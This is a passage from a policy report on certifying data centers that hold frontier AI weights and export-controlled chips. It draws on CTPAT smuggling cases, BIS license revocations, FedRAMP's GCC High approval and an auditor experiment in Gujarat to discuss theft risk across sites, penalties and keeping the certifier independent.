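Criminals have also exploited CTPAT, whose trucking members can use faster border lanes if their drivers pass a background check. Truckinginfo's *C-TPAT Program Leaves Carriers Vulnerable to Drug Smugglers*, citing the Associated Press, reports that the program gave Mexican smugglers a way to get drugs across the border, including 13 tons of marijuana found in three weeks. Judicial Watch, a campaign group, reports in *“Expedited Border Crossing” For Drivers Tied To Terrorism, Drug Smuggling* that a federal audit found CBP had failed for years to exclude high-risk drivers from these lanes.

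Certification can make honest companies targets. The Truckers Report's *Mexican Drug Smugglers Hijack Use of C-TPAT Border Entry System* describes officials' concern that carriers advertising their membership to win customers were also attracting smugglers. Mexican carriers were 6 percent of the approved carriers but had half of the 71 security violations over two years. CT Strategies' *Cargo Smuggling Trends Members Should Know*, a consultancy's guide, warns that smugglers often disguise trucks to look like a company's own, which they can do without the company's cooperation.

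The company's staff may be involved too. In 2019 CBP suspended the shipping line MSC from CTPAT after officers found large amounts of drugs on two of its ships, FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship* reports. According to FreightWaves' *Drugs at sea*, crew members allegedly told a federal agent that fast boats met one of the ships off South America, and that several of the crew helped bring the cocaine aboard and packed it into seven containers. They allegedly said the smugglers supplied new seals to replace the ones the crew broke. CTPAT's rules on seals are of limited use when the crew is helping the smugglers.

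The problem extends beyond MSC. The World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains* (2025) draws on more than 2,600 drug seizures to examine how traffickers use trusted insiders.

We can't tell from these cases how often criminals exploit trusted status. Customs did catch these smugglers, partly because officers can still search anyone. In April 2026, for example, officers found more than 74 pounds of cocaine in a vehicle enrolled in a separate program for trusted travelers, according to Hoodline's *San Ysidro Trusted Traveler Nabbed With 74 Pounds of Coke* (2026).

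Each method has a likely counterpart in data centers. A front company might prefer to rent from a certified operator because officials check its customers less often. A smuggler could pretend to be a certified operator when ordering chips, and a spy could bribe a technician at a site that had passed every inspection.

A spy who wants a particular model has to attack one of the few sites that hold it, whereas a drug smuggler turned away by one trucking company can try hundreds of others. Certified sites with frontier weights would therefore face far more determined attackers than the average data center, and a low failure rate across all certified sites would be a poor measure of the risk at those few.

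### Twenty sites with the same weights

Even if certified operators rarely fail, theft may still be likely when many of them hold the same weights, because the thief needs only one copy. If each site has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft from *n* sites over *t* years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each of 20 sites has a 1 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is 18 percent in one year and 45 percent over three. The 1 percent is an assumption, as nobody knows the real figure. The table gives the three-year result for other values.

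| Yearly chance of theft at each site | 1 site | 5 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |

To keep the risk of any theft across 20 sites below 10 percent over three years, each site would need a yearly risk under about 0.18 percent, or one theft in 570 years. No certifier could confirm a rate that low from experience.

The calculation assumes that every site holds a complete copy the thief could use, that the risk is the same each year, and that thefts at different sites are independent. It also assumes the weights remain worth stealing for all three years. If a model becomes outdated after one year, the chance of it being stolen in that time is 18 percent. But its successors would probably be stored at the same sites, so the chance of losing at least one of the models over three years would still be 45 percent.

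Independence is the least realistic assumption, because many sites use the same software and equipment. At the other extreme, all 20 sites might depend on the same defenses, so an attacker who could get into one could get into all. The chance of at least one theft would then be 1 percent a year, or 3 percent over three years. If half of each site's risk came from a weakness shared by all the sites and half from weaknesses unique to that site, the three-year chance would be 27 percent.

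So if the risk at each site stays the same, shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one theft. Losing the same weights from 20 sites at once is also little worse than losing them from one. But this doesn't justify giving every site the same equipment, because a shared system for managing servers or keys gives attackers another way in and may raise the risk at every site. If the sites hold different models, a single flaw could also expose all of them. A certifier could create such a flaw by requiring every site to use the same product.

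The sites probably won't be equally safe, either. Suppose the average is still 1 percent, but one site has a yearly risk of 10 percent and the other 19 have about 0.5 percent each. The chance of at least one theft in a year is still about 19 percent. Bringing the one bad site up to the standard of the rest would cut that chance to 10 percent, but a certifier couldn't identify the bad site from the average failure rate. CTPAT's incidents are similarly concentrated. The 160 members with more than one incident were involved in at least 85 percent of all incidents.

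### Why one failure matters less for diversion

Losses from diversion add up differently, in proportion to the number of chips diverted. If the 20 sites have 20,000 chips each and 1 percent of the total goes to barred users in a year, the loss is 4,000 of 400,000 chips. The chance that at least one site diverts its chips over three years could also be 45 percent, but a single site that diverted all its chips would account for 5 percent of the total.

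Shared weaknesses don't change the average loss from diversion, but they make very bad years more likely. If all 20 operators used the same firm to check their customers and that firm missed a front company, they might all rent to it at once.

A 1 percent loss matters, since 4,000 H100s are more than enough to train a large model. But smugglers are thought to have brought more than 100 times that many chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A certificate that kept losses at certified sites to 1 percent would be a reasonable basis for lighter licensing, provided officials kept up random checks.

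Reducing the number of copies can lower the risk of theft as much as improving security. Going from 20 sites to five cuts the three-year risk from 45 to 14 percent, about the same as making all 20 sites four times safer. Developers won't always accept this, because they need many chips to serve their customers and often want those chips nearby. They could still keep their newest or most dangerous models at fewer sites.

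Certification could also increase the overall risk of theft by making it easier to open new sites. If ten sites each have a 2 percent yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18 percent. If certification halved the risk at each site but led the developer to use 20 sites, the chance would still be 18 percent.

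## Is the certificate withdrawn when an operator fails?

Some certified operators will fail, however good the standard and the inspections are. How careful the others remain depends partly on what the certifier does next. For an operator that thinks only about money, the threat works like this:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of withdrawal × value of the certificate

Suppose a certificate is worth $50 million to an operator because it avoids a four-month wait for a license on 20,000 chips. The operator could save $10 million by cutting back on guards and monitoring, and the certifier would notice half the time. If the certifier withdrew the certificate every time it noticed, the expected penalty would be $25 million, more than the operator would save. If it withdrew the certificate only a third of those times, the expected penalty would be about $8 million, and the operator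 would profit from the cuts.

The certificate is most valuable while the operator is waiting for chips, and may be worth almost nothing after they arrive unless the operator wants more. Mitch and colleagues found a similar limit in other industries. A nuclear plant can't run without its license, but a company that does little government work can give up its clearance for classified information if the rules become too burdensome.

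Slow licensing strengthens the threat of losing an exemption. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS has been processing license applications more slowly on average, so an operator that lost its exemption would have waited longer for a license.

### What CBP did about members' incidents

CBP's guidance required staff to carry out a "post-incident analysis" whenever a CTPAT member was involved in a security incident, to work out which members were to blame and whether to suspend or remove them. GAO found that staff completed 35 of these analyses for about 2,200 incidents in fiscal years 2020 through 2024.

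Officials said that staff first asked the member for more information, and did a full analysis only if the program's leaders told them to. This may be sensible for a minor seizure, but it didn't follow the guidance. Officials called the guidance outdated and began discussing an update in April 2025. A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the low number, since 2,200 incidents over five years is fewer than three a year for each of the program's 157 employees, although they also had validations to do.

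CBP suspended or removed 166 (35 percent) of the 480 members involved in incidents. The law allows CBP to do this but doesn't require it. Officials said they try to fix security faults with the member before taking action, and they decide each case on its circumstances.

A rate of 35 percent isn't obviously too low, because customs brokers were the largest group among the 480 and may not have been to blame. The bigger concern is that CBP punished 166 members after only 35 analyses. One analysis can cover several members, but CBP probably punished most of these companies without the full investigation that was supposed to establish blame. It may therefore have taken status from some blameless members and let some careless ones keep it.

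GAO also looked at the files of five randomly chosen members. Staff had noted that they would not investigate eight incidents, without explaining why. One of these was a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021 that involved an air carrier. The carrier's later record was as follows:

| Period | Carrier's status | Further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to October 2023 | Member | 37 |
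| October 2023 to April 2024 | Suspended | 3 |
| April to September 2024 | Reinstated | 76 |

One of the last 76 incidents happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. The available records show no further action against the carrier in that fiscal year.

The carrier had about 1.5 incidents a month before its suspension and about 14 a month afterward. Broader logging probably explains part of the rise, because recorded incidents for all member air carriers more than quadrupled in fiscal 2024. But the carrier still accounted for at least 18 percent of that year's air carrier total. The low number during the suspension could mean that the penalty worked, or that staff logged fewer incidents for a company that had temporarily lost its status.

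CBP needed an investigation to find out whether the air carrier had been careless, because a long list of seizures doesn't prove that. After the 2021 seizure, it decided not to investigate.

CBP also kept poor records of its penalties. Of 166 records, 99 had at least one blank entry, and 59 of those lacked both the type of incident and its location. GAO found seven cases with a missing record and 30 apparent duplicates. If each duplicate was a penalty counted twice, CBP punished about 136 members, or 28 percent. The database couldn't export these records for analysis, so CBP would have struggled to count how often it punished members.

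GAO recommended that CBP write criteria for investigations and penalties and record the reason for each decision. CBP has since done so, but it is too early to know whether CBP now acts faster against members with repeated incidents.

### Suspensions in the European Union

The EU's authorized economic operator program would be a useful comparison with CTPAT, but the European Commission doesn't appear to have published reliable counts of suspensions and revocations. National customs authorities must record each one in a shared database. *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), the Commission's reply to a report by the EU's auditors, acknowledges that they don't do this consistently. As a result, the database can't provide accurate figures.

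The Commission has checked the quality of the data since 2021 and tells countries what to correct. It also accepted the auditors' recommendation to monitor whether countries record these decisions, with a target date of 2025. But it pointed out that making the entries is up to the member states.

The gap could matter because a company's status is valid across the EU. If one country suspends a company and doesn't record the suspension, officers in another may keep giving it lighter checks. A data center scheme recognized by several countries would have the same problem, unless a certificate was valid only while a shared register listed it as active.

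The auditors also asked the Commission to explain what counts as "serious and repeated infringements" of the rules, and the Commission agreed. Without a clear definition, two countries could treat the same offense differently, and an operator might apply in the more lenient country.

### Why chip plants in China lost their status

The United States can choose to withdraw trusted status from very large companies. In September 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed three chip plants from the VEU program. They belonged to Samsung, SK Hynix and, on paper, Intel, which had sold its Dalian plant to SK Hynix. A fourth plant, in Nanjing and owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

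The rule was a policy decision and contains no accusation against the plants. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), gives a commercial reason. The Biden administration had let a few foreign companies bring most American equipment into their Chinese plants without licenses, while no American-owned plant had this privilege. The new administration considered this a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It also wanted to stop the plants from expanding or upgrading, so national security may have played a part.

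The companies got 120 days' notice, ending December 31, 2025. BIS said it would license what they needed to keep their existing plants running, but not what they needed to add capacity or improve the technology. It expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year.

BIS eventually replaced the status with simpler annual licenses. The US government granted Samsung and SK Hynix licenses for 2026 just before the deadline, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. These licenses limit how much equipment suppliers can ship. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that both companies were still upgrading their Chinese plants in October 2026 to make more advanced memory chips. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington.

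Annual licenses also give the government bargaining power every year. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) describes negotiations over SK Hynix's request for American equipment to expand the Dalian plant. The company argued that the income would help pay for new factories in New York, where its American subsidiary planned to invest about $45 billion. By early November, the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the expansion, and the two sides were still discussing a separate license to maintain the plant in 2027.

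CBP often let CTPAT members keep their status after repeated incidents, while BIS did almost the reverse and took status from companies it hadn't accused of breaking the rules. Both practices weaken the incentive a certificate provides, because it gives an operator a reason to behave well only if behaving well improves the operator's chance of keeping it. Suppose an honest operator has a 20 percent chance each year of losing a $50 million certificate to a change of policy, and a dishonest one has a 30 percent chance of losing it for any reason. Honesty then saves the operator only $5 million a year on average.

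A data center scheme could reduce this problem by separating the two decisions. A government must be free to change its policy, but it could give honest operators a fixed transition period, as BIS did when it allowed 120 days, while giving none to operators that had cheated.

### After the chips arrive

BIS kept a lot of influence over the plants in China because chipmaking machines need a steady supply of parts and service from American companies. A data center needs much less, so once the 20,000 chips were running at the American company's proposed site in Bahrain, they could work for years with few deliveries. If BIS then withdrew its approval, BIS would stop the next shipment, but the chips already installed would keep running at full speed.

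Shutting the site down would also hurt its customers, who may have done nothing wrong. A hospital or bank can't always move its systems to another provider in a week, and an AI developer would need to find thousands of available chips elsewhere. Customers may also stay with an operator that has lost its certificate. Mitch and colleagues note that when FedRAMP took too long to authorize cloud services, some federal agencies used services that hadn't been authorized.

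The largest operators are the hardest to suspend. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure services, and leading AI developers rent computing power from them. FedRAMP doesn't appear to have suspended Microsoft's authorization after the 2023 breach of its email service. Federal agencies depended on Microsoft for email and had no quick replacement. If a large cloud company expects to keep its certificate after a similar breach, the threat of withdrawal won't influence it much.

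Size alone doesn't protect a company, since BIS acted against the chip plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which are among the largest chipmakers in the world. But BIS could do this because it had a way to keep the plants running, and because most of the cost fell on foreign companies. A certifier would find it much harder to withdraw a certificate from an American cloud company that the government uses.

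Certifying each site separately would help. If a company had 50 certified sites, the certifier could suspend one and leave the other 49 certified. The proposed "trusted United States person" status belongs to the whole company, so withdrawing it over one bad site would end the license exemption for shipments to all the company's foreign sites. Officials would probably hesitate to do that even after a serious failure. With site certificates, if all 50 sites shared flawed software, the certifier would still have to choose between suspending all of them and tolerating the flaw.

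### Stopping new chips and removing weights

The mildest effective penalty is probably to bar the operator from buying new chips while its existing ones keep running. No customer would lose service on the first day, so the certifier would have less reason to hesitate. An operator that replaces its chips every four years buys about a quarter of them each year, so a one-year halt would leave it with noticeably older chips than its competitors. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has already threatened something similar for data centers that miss the 90-day license deadline in its November 2026 rule.

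This penalty can deter a growing company that wants to stay in business, but it does little to stop a smuggler who planned to buy one large batch of chips and disappear. It also doesn't protect model weights already at the site.

In those cases, the developer has to remove the weights from the unsafe site. This is easier than it sounds because the developer normally has another copy, so it can delete the one at that site and send users' requests elsewhere. It also has to delete checkpoints and backups, and replace any decryption keys the site has held. Withholding the keys isn't enough, because a machine already running the model has the weights in its memory until someone shuts it down.

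The difficulty is finding enough chips elsewhere. A developer with five equal sites can lose one without cutting its service only if it normally uses no more than 80 percent of its capacity. With 20 sites it could use up to 95 percent, but more sites mean more places to steal from. A certifier could require developers to keep enough spare capacity to leave any one site. At five sites of 20,000 chips each, this would mean keeping 20,000 chips, worth $600 million, idle on average. Developers would resist that, though they could use the spare chips for interruptible research.

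A compromise is to leave the current model in the data center but withhold the next one until the operator fixes the fault. This protects the newer model, which spies would want most, and users keep the access they already have.

### Fines and bonds

A certifier can also fine the operator. BIS can already impose large fines for breaking export rules. Miller & Chevalier describe a settlement of about $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026, which was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed. By the same formula, the fine for a violation involving $600 million of chips could reach $1.2 billion. But these fines apply only to export violations, so BIS could fine an operator for protecting weights poorly only if the export authorization required good security.

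Fines can rise with the seriousness of the failure and fall if the operator reports it. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million over products that went to Huawei. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges because, it said, Bosch had come forward, cooperated and promptly fixed the problems. Data center operators need a similar incentive to report thefts.

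Fines arrive late, and a front company may have no money left by then. A bond avoids this because the operator deposits the money before the chips arrive. The Commerce Department has used a similar arrangement. In April 2018 it banned the Chinese telecom company ZTE from buying American goods for seven years because ZTE had broken an earlier settlement, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. The case is also an example of a penalty too severe for the government to keep in place.

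The size of the bond depends on what the operator could gain. A bond of 10 percent on $600 million of chips is $60 million. That should be enough to stop an operator from cutting security to save $10 million, even if the certifier catches only one offender in three, because the expected loss is $20 million. It wouldn't stop a smuggler who could resell the chips for $300 million more than they cost. For unfamiliar buyers, the certifier would have to require a much larger bond or rely on inspections and location checks.

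### Disabling chips remotely

In principle, a government could also switch off chips that have already arrived. For example, each chip could require a signed permission that expired every 30 days. If the certifier stopped renewing it, the chip would slow down or stop. A chip smuggled to China would stop too, unless the smuggler could alter its firmware.

Only this remedy would directly take computing power away from an operator that refused to cooperate, but it is also the most dangerous. Someone who stole the signing key could let smuggled chips run indefinitely, and someone who blocked the renewals could shut down data centers around the world. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches, because hackers could exploit them. Foreign customers would also have to trust that Washington wouldn't use the switch in a trade dispute, and the negotiations over the Dalian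 plant won't reassure them.

Slowing the chips down would be safer than stopping them. For instance, a certifier could limit the connections between chips so that a site could still run small models for its customers but not train a large one. Manufacturers would have to build this in, and it wouldn't help with stolen weights.

### Deciding the penalties in advance

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries rarely use their strongest penalties. They usually give a company a plan with deadlines for fixing its faults, and save punishment for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. This works well when a company is willing to improve. CTPAT's officials described much the same approach, but without clear criteria for when to stop being patient.

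A data center certifier could publish those criteria before it issued any certificates. They might look like this:

| Failure | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports or incomplete logs | A repair plan with a 30-day deadline | A fine and no new chips |
| Chips that inspectors can't find | An inspection within days, and no new chips | Loss of the bond and suspension of the site |
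| A barred customer behind a front company | The operator closes the account and rechecks similar customers | Suspension of the site |
| An intruder near the weights | The developer removes the weights | No frontier models until the site passes a new simulated attack |
| Faked records or a refusal to admit inspectors | Immediate suspension of the site | Removal of the company and referral to prosecutors |

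The certifier could still make exceptions, but it would have to publish its reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its enforcement actions online, and the federal health department lists medical data breaches that affect more than 500 people. A data center certifier should name the operator and the penalty at once, but wait to describe a security flaw until the operator has fixed it, because spies would also read the notice.

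Operators will want a hearing before they lose anything, which is reasonable for a fine or a long suspension because the certifier may be wrong and the delay does limited harm. But when there is good evidence of an intruder near the weights, the developer should remove the weights before the hearing, since it can quickly copy them back if the alarm was false.

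## Can the certifier stay independent of those it certifies?

A certifier that has drifted toward serving the firms it certifies, a problem known as capture, can publish strict penalties and avoid imposing them by not finding failures. But missed failures alone don't prove capture, because a certifier may also miss them when it has too few staff or faces very good attackers. For example, CBP fully analyzed few of the incidents involving CTPAT members, but GAO's figures don't show that any member asked for leniency.

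Better evidence would show that the certifier's decisions follow the firm's interests and that an independent certifier would have decided differently. The signs to look for depend on how the certifier lost its independence.

| What goes wrong | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm chooses and pays its auditor | An independent repeat of the audit finds more faults, and the same auditor is stricter when somebody else pays | The site changed between the two visits |
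| An agency has to promote an industry and also police it | Records show that leaders overruled security staff for commercial reasons | The leaders had security evidence that the staff lacked |
| The certifier relies on the firm's expertise | The certifier can't explain its verdict without the firm's help, or approves systems it couldn't examine | The firm's experts were right |
| Several authorities grant the same status and compete for firms | Firms move to the most lenient authority, and others relax their rules to win them back | The authorities read a vague rule differently |

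### When the audited firm pays

The best evidence on payment comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit. Most of the plants in the study were textile factories. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send the readings to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

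Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
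- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

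Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know their readings might be checked. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors had also placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent, so auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

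Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits, compared with roughly 5 percent under the new system. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest among them made most of the reduction. Studies of CTPAT and AEO programs haven't shown any comparable effect on smuggling.

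Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying them. This is strong evidence that the payment system caused much of the false reporting.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could still bribe the auditor it had been assigned. The regulator was also willing to act on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10 percent of the plants, so a certifier that never punished anyone would probably see less improvement.

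Data center audits are also harder to repeat than pollution readings. A second inspector can recount the chips, check the age of the encryption keys and measure how fast data can leave. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's staff vetting would expose a spy, so repeat checks would do less to keep auditors honest about vetting.

### Disputed SOC 2 reports

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who write their SOC 2 security reports. These companies now often collect the evidence for a report with tools bought from software vendors, and some of these vendors refer their customers to particular accountants.

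*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports accountants' complaints that some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. One accountant says that any five reports from certain high-volume firms are identical except for the client's logo. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and available to more companies. The critics have a commercial reason to complain because they compete with the high-volume firms, but accountants who rely on vendors for client referrals face a new conflict of interest. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 clients who pay equal fees, and one vendor referred 80 of them. Failing one client might cost the firm 1 percent of its income, but losing the vendor's referrals could eventually cost it 80 percent.

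In March 2026 the anonymous critic DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, made a much more serious accusation, that the compliance startup Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors.

Delve's founders deny this and call the accusations a smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's *Response to misleading claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that compliance work naturally involves standard wording. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations.

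Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures for very different companies would be much harder to explain than similar wording, since companies that use the same software may describe their controls in the same way. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, told its peer reviewers to look for these signs. When an audit firm seems to work implausibly fast, reviewers may pull about five of its SOC 2 files and compare them, because a single file might show nothing wrong.

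A data center certifier that accepted SOC 2 reports could make the same comparison. It could also ask for the original logs from a few of the tests, which would be harder to fake than a paragraph saying the tests took place.

### How Microsoft's GCC High passed FedRAMP

Government reviewers can come under pressure even though the companies they review don't pay them. ProPublica investigated how FedRAMP approved GCC High, a group of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

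The Justice Department had already approved GCC High for its own use when the application reached FedRAMP in April 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data in transit between servers. Microsoft eventually sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out those details. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, the reviewers still didn't have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

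Microsoft then looked for support elsewhere in the government. According to a Justice Department official, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work, two attendees told ProPublica.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of its many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reason given in an internal summary was that a refusal would affect agencies already using it.

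Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and has met the conditions. Bergin says FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and argues that the program should have accepted the findings of outside assessors it had accredited. Former reviewers respond that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, says it has strengthened the program's oversight since 2020. It didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High.

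The reviewers wrote that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and FedRAMP overrode them largely because agencies already depended on the product. This is much better evidence of lost independence than a security breach would be, though it doesn't prove that GCC High is insecure.

The reviewers resisted for more than four years, so they hadn't simply adopted Microsoft's view. A bigger problem was that agencies could use GCC High during the review, which made refusal harder with every month of delay. A data center certifier could avoid this by keeping frontier weights out of a site until the review is complete.

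FedRAMP also has two jobs that can conflict. The government created it in 2011 to speed up the move to cloud services while making sure they were secure. Its director has said that its remaining staff of about two dozen are "entirely focused on" delivering approvals at a record pace. A reviewer who has to meet a target for approvals has a reason to stop asking questions. GSA now says the program's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

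The US Commerce Department would face a similar conflict if it certified data centers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces controls on chip exports, while other parts of the department promote American exports, including AI. Critics could show that this conflict had weakened a certificate only if they had records of BIS staff recommending a refusal and officials overruling them to secure a sale.

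Microsoft later hired both Rogers and Lisa Monaco, a former deputy attorney general. The company says that Rogers's hiring was unrelated to the review and that both hirings followed ethics rules. The jobs don't prove that either official did Microsoft a favor. A certifier could prevent such doubts by barring its reviewers from working for an operator for two years after they leave, though this would make experts harder to recruit.

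### One status and 27 national authorities

Authorized economic operators handle more than 80 percent of the EU's exports and about three-quarters of its imports, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023). Because their status is valid across the EU, careless certification in one country puts the others at risk.

The European Court of Auditors examined the program in five countries over 2019–2022. The Irish Times lists them as Ireland, Bulgaria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain, while Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied* lists Belgium instead of Bulgaria. Each country had its own interpretation of the "serious" or "repeated" infringements for which a company can lose its status. Ireland had no clear definition and decided case by case.

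The auditors also found that when a customs authority asked its counterparts in other countries whether an applicant met the requirements, they didn't have to reply. The Netherlands, for example, could certify a company without hearing about violations in Spain that the Spanish authorities knew of. The auditors also recommended closer checks on whether countries coordinate their monitoring of companies with sites in several places.

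The auditors concluded that the program improves supply-chain security, and they found that the countries they visited had sound systems for granting the status.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted the recommendations and planned to address the missing replies through the EU's customs reform. But it said it couldn't guarantee that countries would coordinate their monitoring, because that is up to them. It had visited all member states from 2019 to 2022 and found that some granted the program's benefits properly, while the situation in others was less clear.

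The reform proposal cites the auditors' findings and "divergent national practices", according to a draft report from the European Parliament. The proposal would set up an EU Customs Authority to run a shared data system and help the Commission and member states supervise customs work. Customs would also have to suspend any company involved in fraud that has the new "trust and check" status, according to Parltrack's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority*. It is unclear how far national practices have converged since the audit.

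These findings show inconsistency, but not that countries compete to be lenient. EU law limits such competition by generally making a company apply in the country where it keeps its main customs accounts. Ireland even made it harder for companies certified elsewhere to get certain benefits, because they had to point out their status.

Competition could be stronger for data centers. A government that wants the investment and taxes from a large site has a reason to certify it quickly. If several countries issued the same certificate, they could exchange inspectors and publish how often a foreign team found faults that the local team missed. A country whose inspectors regularly missed more faults than others would deserve more suspicion than one that simply approved many sites.

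### Few operators and few auditors

Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms available for the experiment. A program for frontier data centers might have only a handful of operators and few teams able to imitate a foreign intelligence service. An auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a bad report. Many of the best auditors would also have worked for the operators or hope to in the future.

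The operators' own experts would probably also help write the standard, because they know things about these systems that outsiders don't. They already work with the SL5 Task Force, whose draft still lacks several important numbers. These might be missing because of the companies' influence, or just because the draft is version 0.1. Influence would be the better explanation if later versions still lacked the numbers after independent experts had proposed workable ones, and the records showed that operators had objected.

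An industry-led certifier would have the most difficulty staying independent, because the companies it judged would also control its standard. A government certifier that borrowed all its experts from those companies might not be much more independent.

### Which safeguards would help

Assigning auditors at random would prevent an operator from shopping for a lenient one. But if only six audit firms were qualified and three had recently sold other services to the operator, excluding those would leave three, and the operator would keep meeting the same auditors. The certifier could draw each team from several firms, which would make it harder for an operator to build a relationship with the whole team. It could also train its own testers, though that would take years.

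Pooled fees are easier to arrange. If 20 frontier sites had 20,000 chips each, a charge of $30 per chip per year would cover the $12 million cost of yearly simulated attacks on all of them. The charge should apply to every site above a certain size, whether or not it has a certificate. If only certified sites paid, the certifier would lose money each time it withdrew a certificate, and the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the certifier. Charging uncertified sites would probably require a law.

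Repeat checks matter most because they let a certifier find out whether its auditors are telling the truth. At the rate used in Gujarat, a second team would recheck only four of the 20 sites each year, and an auditor who falsified reports on one site would have about an even chance of escaping a recheck for three years. With so few sites, the certifier could repeat some tests at all of them.

A second team may find a way in that an honest first team missed, so one disagreement is weak evidence of dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something secretly and see whether the auditor reports it, which would give a clearer answer. For instance, resident inspectors could disconnect ten chips that were still on the inventory. An auditor who then reported a complete count either hadn't counted or had lied. The inspectors would need to keep the test secret from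 the operator's staff, who might warn the auditor.

The certifier should publish how often each auditor passes a site and how often a repeat check disagrees, without describing the flaws found. It should also have to disclose when its leaders overrule the reviewers, and why. FedRAMP partly did this by warning agencies about GCC High, but the public learned of the reviewers' doubts from ProPublica. Publication wouldn't stop an official determined to overrule the reviewers, but it would give developers a reason to keep their weights elsewhere.

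A separate inspectorate would help with the conflict between promoting an industry and policing it. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspectorate can also oversee private auditors. Since 2002, the United States has had a separate board that inspects and can fine the auditors of public companies, although the companies still choose and pay those auditors.

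The board found far fewer audits with too little evidence in its 2025 inspections than in 2024, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The auditors may have improved or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and somebody would have to recheck a sample of the inspectors' work to find out which. An inspectorate can also weaken if its budget depends on officials who want quick approvals. FedRAMP's annual budget is now $10 million, its lowest in a decade, so an inspectorate would be safer with income from the pooled fees.

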